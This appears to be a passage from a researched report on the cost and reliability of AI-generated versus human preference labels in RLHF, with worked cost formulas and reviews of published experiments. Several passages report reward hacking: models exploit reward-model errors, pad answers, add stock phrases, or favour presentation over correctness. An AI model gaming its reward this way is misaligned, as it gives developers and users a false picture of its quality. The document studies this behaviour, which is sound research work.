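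*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports an experiment in which the model that scored the answers was identical to the one at the start of training, so no stronger model was involved. People still preferred the trained model's conversation 66% of the time. AI feedback can therefore do more than pass on a stronger model's ability, though the experiment doesn't show whether imitating a stronger model would have worked better.

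The choice of training method probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues used DPO, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO outperformed DPO by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data helped more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Sharma and colleagues kept their main claim in the version they published at NeurIPS 2024.

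A developer with access to a strong model can spend part of the budget on that model's answers, train on them, and then check whether adding its judgements improves the results further.

### Why a simulator needed worse labels

Dubois and colleagues instead wanted to use AI feedback to compare training methods. They asked whether a method that did well with AI labels would also do well with human ones. If so, researchers could test ten methods cheaply with AI labels and pay for human labels only for the best one.

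Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were too consistent to reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels. With human labels, training harder improved the model at first and then made it worse, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of people's preferences and the model being trained eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors. With the GPT-4 labels, the scores kept rising, so a researcher who relied on them would have trained for too long.

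The researcher would also have picked the wrong method. Best-of-1024 sampling, in which the model writes 1,024 answers and the reward model picks one, looked much better than PPO in the GPT-4 simulation, but people preferred PPO.

The team therefore made the simulated labels noisier. Using 13 annotators instead of one helped, but reversing 25% of the labels at random mattered most. Of the three rates they tried (17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that reproduced the over-optimisation.

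Adding this noise also saved money. Coin flips replaced half the labels and were wrong half the time, so they reversed a quarter of all labels. Only the other half required an API request, so the training labels cost $6 per 1,000, a fiftieth of the human price. The evaluation labels, which had no added noise, cost $12 per 1,000, or a twenty-fifth of the human price.

The noisy simulator ranked training methods almost exactly as people did. Across all the models, including some the team hadn't trained, such as GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. For those outside models, the simulator only had to score finished answers. Among the six models the team had trained, the correlation was 0.94, which means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places and the rest matched. A high correlation is less impressive with so few models. The tests also covered only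 short, simple instructions and one base model.

A method that performs best in the simulator still needs adjustment before training on human labels. The best setting for the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

PPO training on the noisy labels did not improve the model. People preferred the trained model to Davinci003 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% for the model before PPO. A developer who wants to use the model should buy the most accurate labels available, but one who wants to predict the results of human feedback also needs labels with a realistic amount of error.

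### When the judge can't solve the problem

The random errors in *AlpacaFarm* were deliberate and spread evenly over all prompts. Researchers at Tencent found in *HRLAIF* that a judge does a different kind of damage when it fails on one type of prompt. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and people checked its labels on about 500 sampled pairs for each main type of prompt. With ties excluded, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

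| Type of prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with the correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | Not used |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | Not used |

GPT-3.5 often couldn't solve the problems it was scoring, and it gave higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers. A model trained on such labels learns to prioritize presentation over correctness.

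On 240 test prompts, human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, with a win rate of 58%. But when they judged each answer on its own, they found 140 of the trained model's answers satisfactory, compared with 151 of the starting model's. In one example, both models correctly calculated the cost of a haircut with a tip, and the trained model won because it also explained the calculation. In another, the evaluators asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, and the trained model supplied it along with many more lines and an inaccurate commentary.

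A difference of 11 prompts could be partly chance, but the model's average on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. A developer who looked only at which answers people preferred would have missed this decline.

Giving the judge the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions fixed much of the problem. The judge then only had to check whether each answer reached the right result and, if several did, compare their reasoning. After training on these labels, the model gave 156 satisfactory answers, and its benchmark average at 360 steps was still 47.3. The better labels mainly prevented the damage. They did not make the model better at mathematics, where evaluators found 25% of its answers satisfactory both before and after training.

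The correction was also cheap, raising the price of labelling a prompt with nine answers from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Having three people judge one pair of answers cost ¥6.3. At that rate, all 36 pairs would cost ¥227, although the paper gives a total of about ¥150. By either figure, human labels cost more than 400 times as much. However, the correction requires answers already known to be correct, and some questions, such as which of two apologies is more gracious, have no correct answer.

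Models have improved greatly at mathematics since GPT-3.5, so a 2026 model used as a judge should recognise many more correct solutions unaided. It would still have difficulty judging solutions to harder questions that it can't answer itself. Developers of leading models most need reliable feedback on these questions.

### Position, length and a judge's own style

In studies by Google, Tencent, and Dubois and colleagues, AI judges could change their verdict when the same answers appeared in a different order. Google's researchers found this position bias especially in smaller models.

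Position bias is the easiest to remove. Dubois and colleagues put the answers in random order and had the judge read them once, which avoids paying for a second pass in swapped order. Position will still make some individual labels wrong, but the errors no longer favour either model, so they behave like noise.

A preference for long answers is harder to deal with because people have it too. In *AlpacaFarm*, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. People chose answers containing lists 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%. The simulated annotators did well by the standard of agreement with people, but training on either kind of label makes models wordier. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and picking the best of 16 answers according to a reward model raised the average to 570.

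A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. Google's researchers therefore checked whether length alone explained their results, and found that both trained models still beat the starting model after they corrected for length. A developer can make a similar correction, but first has to decide how much of people's preference for longer answers the model should copy.

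Swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove an AI judge's bias toward its own model's answers. This bias matters most when a dataset mixes answers from several models, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models, including itself. Any such bias would teach a student model to imitate GPT-4's style even where people like another style as much. When both answers come from the model being trained, neither is the judge's own, but the judge may still give a higher score to the one more like its own writing.

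Using a judge from another company avoids direct favouritism but may introduce other differences. Cui and colleagues also had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the pairs on which at least two of the three students agreed. It gave their model an average win rate of 76.1%, compared with 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the students.

This evidence doesn't show how strong these biases are in 2026 judges. A more capable judge should be better at noticing that a long answer is wrong, but it may still prefer the longer answer when both are right. A developer can measure a new judge's biases directly by swapping the order of the answers, padding an answer with empty sentences, or comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on answers written by the same model as the judge.

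### Why more labels don't remove a bias

AI labels are so cheap that a developer might hope to make up for their faults by buying more. This works for random errors but not for errors that all the labels share. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's, and estimates this from n independent judgements. The expected squared error of the estimate is

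mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The bias is how far the judge's average verdict is from people's. The variance measures how much individual judgements scatter around the judge's average, and for a yes-or-no judgement with probability p it is p(1 − p). Buying more judgements increases n, which shrinks the variance term but leaves the bias term unchanged.

*AlpacaFarm* contains the numbers for a worked example. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to Davinci003's 52.9% of the time, while the simulated annotators preferred them 61.4% of the time. If we take the human figure as the truth, the simulated annotators have a bias of 8.5 percentage points, or 0.085. The variance is 0.249 for people and 0.237 for the simulated annotators. A human judgement costs 30 cents and a simulated one costs 1.2 cents. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the error.

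| Budget | Human judgements | Typical error | AI judgements | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 | 15.8 points | 250 | 9.0 points |
| $10 | 33 | 8.7 points | 833 | 8.7 points |
| $30 | 100 | 5.0 points | 2,500 | 8.6 points |
| $300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 25,000 | 8.5 points |

Below about $10, the AI judgements give the better estimate because ten people's opinions are mostly noise. Above it, the human judgements are better, and the gap keeps growing. Setting the two errors equal gives the exact budget:

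budget = (human price × human variance − AI price × AI variance) / bias²

= (0.30 × 0.249 − 0.012 × 0.237) / 0.085² ≈ $9.95

Lower API prices hardly change this result. If the AI judgements were free, the break-even budget would rise only to about $10.35. Reducing the bias has a much larger effect because the formula squares it. With a bias of one point instead of 8.5, human feedback would be the better choice only for budgets above roughly $720.

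Expensive experts also raise the break-even budget. If a comparison by the hypothetical dermatologist costs $39 and has the same variance as one by a crowdworker, the break-even budget is about $1,340 for a bias of 8.5 points and $97,000 for a bias of one point. So a small research group may sensibly accept a slightly biased AI judge for medical questions and still hire people for everyday ones.

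Fixed costs also raise the break-even budget. Dubois and colleagues offered $6.50 for their qualification test, and 34 people took it, for a total of $221 before any usable labels were collected. Including that sum would raise the break-even budget in the main example from $10 to about $231.

Biased annotators can still compare two similar models accurately. The simulated annotators overrated GPT-4 by 9.2 points and ChatGPT by 8.5, so their gap between the two was 17.6 points, close to the human figure of 16.9. But they underrated Davinci001, a weaker model, by 8.1 points, so their gap between it and GPT-4 was 54.6 points, compared with 37.3 for human annotators. This helps explain how the simulator could rank models so well while getting their individual scores wrong.

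The $10 threshold in the example is for estimating a single number, not for training a whole model. A reward model has to learn preferences over thousands of prompts, and 33 human comparisons would teach it almost nothing. Training can also make a bias more harmful. If a judge overrates long answers, an evaluation that uses it will have skewed scores. A model trained on the judge's labels is rewarded for long answers, so it learns to write more of them. But a judge's bias may affect only some kinds of prompt, so the developer can then use AI labels for most of the data and pay people to label the rest.

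## How far can a small number of human labels be stretched?

Mixing human and AI labels can cut costs without making the data worse. In one experiment, replacing almost two thirds of the human labels in a dataset with AI labels produced a better reward model. In another, roughly 100,000 human-checked pairs guided the selection of 26 million. But these results depend on choosing the right items for people to label, and one of the largest reported savings comes from an experiment that used no human annotators.

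### Which items should go to a person?

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to label 10,000 comparisons. A human label costs 50 cents and an AI label costs one cent, so the whole dataset would cost $5,000 with human labels or $100 with AI labels. Using only AI labels would leave $900, and each human label used in place of an AI label adds 49 cents, so the developer can afford 1,836 human labels.

The table divides the items into three types, with invented accuracies.

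| Type of item | Number | AI label correct | Human label correct | Extra cost per additional correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate requests | 2,000 | 55% | 80% | $1.96 |
| Everyday requests | 5,000 | 75% | 78% | $16.33 |
| Specialist questions | 3,000 | 85% | 75% | None gained |

With AI labels alone, 7,400 labels would be correct. If the developer sent 1,836 randomly chosen items to people, the expected total would rise to only 7,464, because some of those items would be specialist questions, which people get wrong more often than the AI does. If all 1,836 were delicate requests, the total would be 7,859. Having people label everything would produce fewer correct labels, 7,750, and cost five times as much.

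The developer should send an item to a person if

value of a correct label × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) > human price − AI price

With a fixed budget, this means ranking items by expected gain per extra dollar and working down the list until the money runs out or the gain reaches zero. In the example, the highest total is 8,050 correct labels, at a cost of $3,530, and spending more would make the dataset worse.

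In practice, the developer doesn't know these accuracies. Buying both kinds of label for a few hundred items would show where people and the AI disagree, but not which label is correct. Correct labels also differ in value, since a reward model learns less from the thousandth example of a problem than from the first.

### Predicting the best mixture

Researchers can get around both difficulties if they judge a whole mixture of labels by the reward model it produces. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, did this. They built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons, and collected labels for it from both GPT-4 and crowdworkers on the recruitment platform Prolific.

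The method has four steps:

1. Describe each item by features such as the length of the prompt, the similarity of the two answers, the complexity of the request and how much discomfort it might cause.
2. Make mixtures of human and AI labels, train a reward model on each, and record its score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the number of human-labelled items with each feature.
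4. Simulate new mixtures, predict their scores without training any more reward models, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

The regression is quadratic, so it can represent human labels that help at first and then stop helping. Here is an invented example with a single feature, where h is the number of human-labelled items in thousands:

predicted score = 70 + 1.6h − 0.16h²

The prediction is 70 with no human labels, 74 with 5,000 and 70 again with 10,000. In this case, people and the AI are equally good overall, but a mixture of their labels is better than either alone.

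On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labelled dataset. The researchers found similar patterns on three other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. At the prices in the earlier example, 10,000 labels in this proportion would cost $1,913 instead of $5,000. That excludes the cost of building the predictor, which required both human and AI labels for every item in MultiPref and repeated training of reward models. The method therefore saves money only if the developer can reuse the predictor on new data.

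Moderately sensitive or moderately complex items gained most from human labels. Miranda suggests that simple items may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model. If so, a developer that sends its hardest items to ordinary crowdworkers may be wasting money.

The article compares the mixture with all-human labels but doesn't discuss how well GPT-4's labels did alone. If they did as well as the mixture, the human labels added nothing. The choice of RewardBench as the test is another weakness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 doesn't reliably improve results on seven newer tests, so a mixture chosen for its RewardBench score could be a poor choice for other purposes.

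### From 100,000 human checks to 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, from Skywork AI, used people to find out which existing labels could be trusted. It collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs were at least partly written by language models.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. Annotators checked the labels on some pairs, and language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. It then searched the public data for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. It retrieved up to eight for each mistake, but only one for a pair that the reward model had got right with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels,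 so each human label could influence the labels of many other pairs.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. The team kept a public pair if this model agreed with the original label and either the best first-stage reward model or the language models did too. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

Filtering mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

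The finished reward models were also useful for training. A Llama model trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was the same size, averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks. It averaged 34.4 when trained with one of the company's older, 27-billion-parameter reward models.

### What did the people contribute?

The team repeated the eight first-stage rounds without human guidance, using only language models and a reward model to filter the pairs. The resulting reward model scored 74.2 on average, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 72.2 with no filtering. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance but to only 74.5 without it.

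However, the human annotators had a lot of help. They received AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and they had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, though they made the final decision. In a separate experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Adding the notes raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with external tools raised it to 3.2. A developer that hires crowdworkers without providing these tools shouldn't expect the same benefit.

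Stronger AI judges might also need less human help. A vote among all the project's language models averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the trained 8-billion-parameter reward model. The team used some of these models only in the final stage, and couldn't afford to run the latest reasoning models on the whole dataset. The experiment shows that people helped the judges the team could afford, but a developer with a larger budget or cheaper models might get a different result.

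### Do the numbers fit?

Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project, with some unpaid help from the paper's authors. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate, and the team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

Over the project's nine months, or about 39 weeks, that comes to between 78,000 and 117,000 annotations. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that "fewer than 500K" pairs went through full human verification. Even at 3,000 a week, 500,000 would have taken more than three years. The two statements are compatible only if 500,000 is a very loose upper limit. The paper also recommends budgeting for a human-checked set of around 100,000 pairs, which supports the lower estimate.

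By the lower estimate, people checked 0.3% to 0.45% of the final 26 million pairs. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, their labels cost about $8,000 to $82,000, excluding the authors' time, the computing and the language models' labels.

The paper also gives a formula for planning such a project:

budget ≈ human price × human-checked pairs + AI price × AI-labelled pairs + filtering price × filtered pairs

Its worked example assumes a budget of $50,000 and prices of 50 cents per human-checked pair, 5 cents per AI-labelled pair and 1 cent per filtered pair. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 human-checked pairs and the other $25,000 on 500,000 AI-labelled pairs plus several million filtered ones. But the AI-labelled pairs alone would use up the second $25,000, and three million filtered pairs would cost another $30,000. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human-checked pairs, 200,000 AI-labelled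 pairs and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

### Choosing the answers before buying the label

A developer can also save money by not labelling uninformative pairs. Active selection uses a model's current predictions to decide which labels to buy next. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight models each answered every prompt, and active selection chose which two answers to compare.

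The selection relies on a reward model that gives each answer a predicted reward r and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty comes from a group of small networks that each predict the reward separately, and it is large when they disagree. This gives a range for every answer:

upper bound = r + βσ, lower bound = r − βσ

Here β sets the width of the range. One of the paper's two new methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest possible difference, measured from the upper bound of one answer to the lower bound of the other. Suppose β is 1 and there are three answers:

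| Answer | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

DeltaUCB compares A with C, even though B has the lowest predicted reward, because C might be much worse than B. The largest possible difference between A and C is 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4, compared with 3 between A and B. Labeling this pair also reduces the uncertainty about answers like C. After every 64 prompts, the researchers retrained the reward model on the labels collected so far.

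The other new method, DRTS, draws random values from the ranges, then picks the answer with the highest value in one draw and the answer with the lowest value in another. Both methods are designed to pair answers that differ greatly in quality. Older selection methods, designed to find the best answer, often paired two excellent ones, and training on those pairs worked worse than training on random pairs.

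The table compares five ways of choosing pairs for the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. The gains are in percentage points over the starting model. For the chat model, they are averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | Answers to judge per prompt | Gain for a chat model trained with DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
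| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One large and one small Qwen model, with the large one assumed better | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better chat model than 60,000 random ones. At 50 cents a label, that would cut the bill from $30,000 to $5,000 or less. Reward models needed far more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match the result of using the full dataset without active selection. A developer who plans to train a separate reward model can expect to save about a third of the bill rather than five sixths. Even that saving is uncertain, because the average gains for reward models over five repeated runs were 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, close to the gain from random pairs in the table.

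The last row shows that DPO can train a chat model without these labels. Always preferring the larger Qwen model's answer had no annotation cost and gave the highest average, though mainly because of one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. This rule also produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two other training algorithms.

An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, provided all the labels in these experiments, scoring each answer on four criteria. The reduction in the number of labels was therefore measured only with AI labels, and nobody has yet shown that it would be the same with human ones. It might well be, since people also find it easier to judge answers that differ clearly in quality.

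Active selection requires more than new labels. To select 10,000 pairs, the developer needs 300,000 answers, although Melikidze and colleagues found that a smaller but varied group of models could still work well. The method also depended on earlier human work, because the researchers built their selection model on one of the Skywork reward models. A developer in a field without a good reward model might need many more labels before the predictions became useful.

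### Large or small differences?

Other researchers recommend almost the opposite kind of pair. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, kept the one-third of a dataset where the answers were all good and similar in quality. They scored the answers in UltraFeedback by their similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, which cost about half a cent per item.

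They then trained a Llama 3 model with SimPO, a variant of DPO. The model trained on the selected third won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 17.5% with the full dataset and 4.2% with the third that had the largest differences in quality. With ordinary DPO, training on the selected third gave a slightly lower win rate than training on the full dataset, 17.7% against 18.2%. These experiments reused GPT-4's existing labels. On a smaller dataset labeled by people, all the methods scored within about a percentage point of one another on AlpacaEval.

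The quality of the preferred answers is a more likely explanation for the conflict than the training algorithm, since DRTS and DeltaUCB also did well with SimPO. The preferred answers in DRTS averaged 4.75 out of 5, so the model had excellent answers to learn from as well as bad ones to avoid. In Lee and colleagues' high-difference group, the best of the four available answers may often have been mediocre. A developer could test this explanation by comparing large and small differences while keeping the preferred answer the same.

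Developers could also combine active selection with a mix of human and AI labels, but the savings might not multiply. DRTS and DeltaUCB favour pairs with a large difference in quality, which a cheap AI judge can often label correctly. A developer that selects pairs this way to save on human labels may find that few of the selected pairs need a human label.

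## How can developers produce feedback by their own computation?

A developer can run a judge on its own machines, generate pairs of answers in which one is almost certain to be better, check answers with a program, or have a judge mark answers against a rubric. Most of these methods still rely on work that people did earlier.

### A judge with written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data in RLHF, according to Lambert. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 short principles for the models to apply in each of two training stages.

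In the first stage, a model that already gave helpful answers responded to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers drew a principle at random and told the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model wrote four successive revisions for each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

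In the second stage, a language model replaced the human labeller. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers gave them to a separate judge model as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the principles. They took the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" and scaled them to add up to 1. If the probabilities were 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the label would be 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than labels that only named a winner, probably because the judge's probabilities matched how often it was right fairly closely.

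The judge labelled 182,831 comparisons. At the 36 cents per comparison that Bansal and colleagues later paid on Mechanical Turk, human labels would have cost about $66,000. But the project still relied on a lot of human work. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, people wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the original helpful model had learned from human feedback.

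Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful than models trained entirely on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It also almost never refused without an explanation. After too much training, however, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the developer wanted.

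### A model that judges itself

Anthropic's judge stayed the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model to write and judge answers, so that its judging could improve too. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers by OpenAssistant's volunteers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as the volunteers did.

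In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, with a maximum score of five. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs, which required at least 47,568 scores. The second used 6,942 pairs.

Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with the volunteers' rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-ranked judging examples had raised agreement more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before the first round.

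The average answer also became 2.3 times as long, which may have helped the model win, since GPT-4 judged the benchmark. In a small blind test with 50 prompts, the researchers, like GPT-4, judged the later models to be better. The model improved less in mathematics and reasoning than in other subjects. Yuan and colleagues didn't investigate whether it had learned to exploit its own scoring.

A self-judging model can also reinforce its own mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a simplified version in which the reward is

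r(answer) = log(probability the model gives to that answer)

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. The wrong answer's reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.3), or about 0.69, so training makes the mistake more common. Training on this reward helps if the most likely answer is usually right. The paper cites experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

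Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also narrow the range of what it writes, a problem known as model collapse. Lambert considers this largely avoidable if developers filter the output strictly, remove duplicates, and add human data or answers from other models.

### Renting machines or paying for an API

A developer that wants a stronger judge than its own model can download one. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared downloadable judges with GPT-4o while building an openly documented family of models at Ai2. They had five models judge the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then used DPO to train a model on each set of labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 for labels from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. In a separate test, changing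 the random seed moved the average of an 8-billion-parameter model by up to 0.3 points, so GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were practically equal as judges.

The team nevertheless chose GPT-4o. It was easy to use, cost less per request, and could process large batches quickly. Running a judge therefore doesn't necessarily save money. It does if the developer needs more judgements than

break-even volume = fixed cost / (API cost per judgement − own cost per judgement)

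The developer's cost per comparison is the hourly price of the machines divided by the number of comparisons they make in an hour. Suppose eight GPUs, the processors that run language models, rent for $3 an hour each and together run a judge model with 70 billion parameters. At 10 comparisons a second, they make 36,000 an hour for $24, or about 0.07 cents each. Setting up and testing the judge takes another $5,000 of staff time. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

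The table uses the API prices from the earlier Google example, with 830 input tokens and two passes per comparison. For the row with reasoning, it assumes the developer's machines slow to one comparison a second.

| API judge | API cost per comparison | Own cost per comparison | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023, verdict only | 5.0 cents | 0.07 cents | 101,000 |
| GPT-4o in 2025, verdict only | 0.42 cents | 0.07 cents | 1.4 million |
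| GPT-4o in 2025, 2,000 tokens of reasoning per pass | 4.4 cents | 0.67 cents | 134,000 |
| deepseek-v4-flash in 2026, verdict only | 0.03 cents | 0.07 cents | Never |

Falling API prices have made it harder to save money this way. A developer needs 14 times as many comparisons to break even against GPT-4o as against GPT-4 at its 2023 price. Renting machines for this judge is never cheaper than using deepseek-v4-flash, however many comparisons the developer needs, though a smaller judge might be.

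Renting is even less attractive when the machines are sometimes idle, because a developer pays the same rent whether or not its judge is running, while a provider can fill its machines with many customers' requests. If the machines in the example are idle half the time, the break-even volume against GPT-4o rises to about 1.7 million.

Renting machines to run a judge model looks better than using an API for repeated training runs. Scoring four million answers once each means processing as much text as two million comparisons. The first run would cost about $8,300 with GPT-4o and $6,300 with the developer's own judge, including set-up. A second run would cost another $8,300 through the API but $1,300 on rented machines. A developer training a general assistant may also prefer a judge whose license allows training on its output, because the main API providers forbid using theirs to train competing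 models.

A developer could also train a specialised judge, but Lambert says published training recipes rarely use one. The leading general models already have extensive training in judging, so he recommends a custom judge only for tasks that depend on private information.

### Pairs with a known order

A developer can avoid judging answers by asking a model for two answers of different quality. In Lambert's example, one prompt asks for a description of the ocean with a lowercase requirement, and the other leaves that requirement out.

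In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to qualities that code can't check. They made two versions of each prompt, one asking for a harmless answer and one for a harmful answer, and always labelled the answer to the harmless version as better. They kept the wording as similar as possible so that the answers would differ mainly in harmfulness. They did the same for helpfulness and the quality of story outlines, using about 40,000 prompts for each task.

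Some labels will be wrong because models don't always follow instructions. Suppose 90% of the answers to the "harmless" prompt are harmless, but so are 30% of the answers to the "harmful" one. If the two answers are independent, the label is right for 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7) and reversed for 3% (0.1 × 0.3). In the remaining 34%, both answers are harmless or both are harmful. If a program could recognise these pairs, the developer could discard them and keep about 66 of every 100 pairs, 63 of them correctly labelled.

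The method had a larger advantage when a weaker model created the data. Yang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B to create two sets of training data. In one, the prompts used to generate each pair of answers determined which answer was labeled better. In the other, LLaMA-7B judged two answers to the same prompt. People then compared the models trained on each set, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. For helpfulness, the model trained on pairs labeled by their prompts scored 5.88 and the other scored 3.12. With data from the larger LLaMA-30B, the scores were almost equal, at 4.51 and 4.49.

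The researchers also had LLaMA-7B relabel the constructed pairs. When GPT-4 compared the resulting models for helpfulness, it chose the one trained on the original labels 86% of the time. At this size, LLaMA was more reliable at writing a deliberately better or worse answer than at telling the two apart, contrary to the usual rule that judging is easier than writing. With LLaMA-30B, relabelling did no harm on this task.

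Constructed pairs save computation because no judge model has to read both answers. But the developer has to name the desired quality in advance, and the model may learn a crude version of it. For example, when someone asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained to be helpful wrote a long paragraph that credited him with the video camera. Yang and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on one-line answers such as "The light bulb," although the short answer is closer to the truth.

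These pairs also tend to contrast a good answer with an obviously bad one. A model that already avoids obvious mistakes learns less from them, as it would from an old set of human comparisons. A developer could ask for answers closer in quality, but then more of the labels would be wrong.

### Rewards from an automatic check

For some prompts, a program can decide whether an answer is correct. Lambert and colleagues used such checks in the final training stage of Tülu 3 and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the model receives

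reward = 10 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails

As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The check replaces the reward model, so the developer needs no comparisons for this stage.

The team used 29,946 prompts. About half were math problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, which came with answers, so a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the correct one. The other half combined ordinary requests with requirements that code can test, and each type of requirement had its own checking function.

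Reinforcement learning costs far more than checking the answers, which is almost free. The run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 65 hours on eight GPUs, and the run for the 405-billion-parameter model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs. At the assumed $3 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $1,600 and $35,000. Much of that pays for generating answers and updating the model, which other forms of reinforcement learning also require.

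| Benchmark | 8B model before | 8B model after | 405B model before | 405B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The smaller model improved on the skills in its training prompts but gained only 0.4 points on average, and its safety score fell. Some trial versions did even better on GSM8K and IFEval but got worse at other tasks. Scores generally fell when the team let the model move too far from its starting point. Developers who use a verifiable reward still need to test the model on skills that the reward doesn't check.

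Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results worse on GSM8K and more erratic on average. The verifiable reward therefore had benefits beyond being cheaper than learned preferences.

This method also requires a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, so most sets of 16 attempts contain nothing to reward. Developers therefore usually start with a model that can solve some of the problems.

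Automated checks can also be wrong. A program that takes the last number in a response as the answer will extract 2 from "The total is 42, which I checked 2 times" and mark the correct answer, 42, as wrong. A check that looks only at the final answer will also accept a correct answer reached by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

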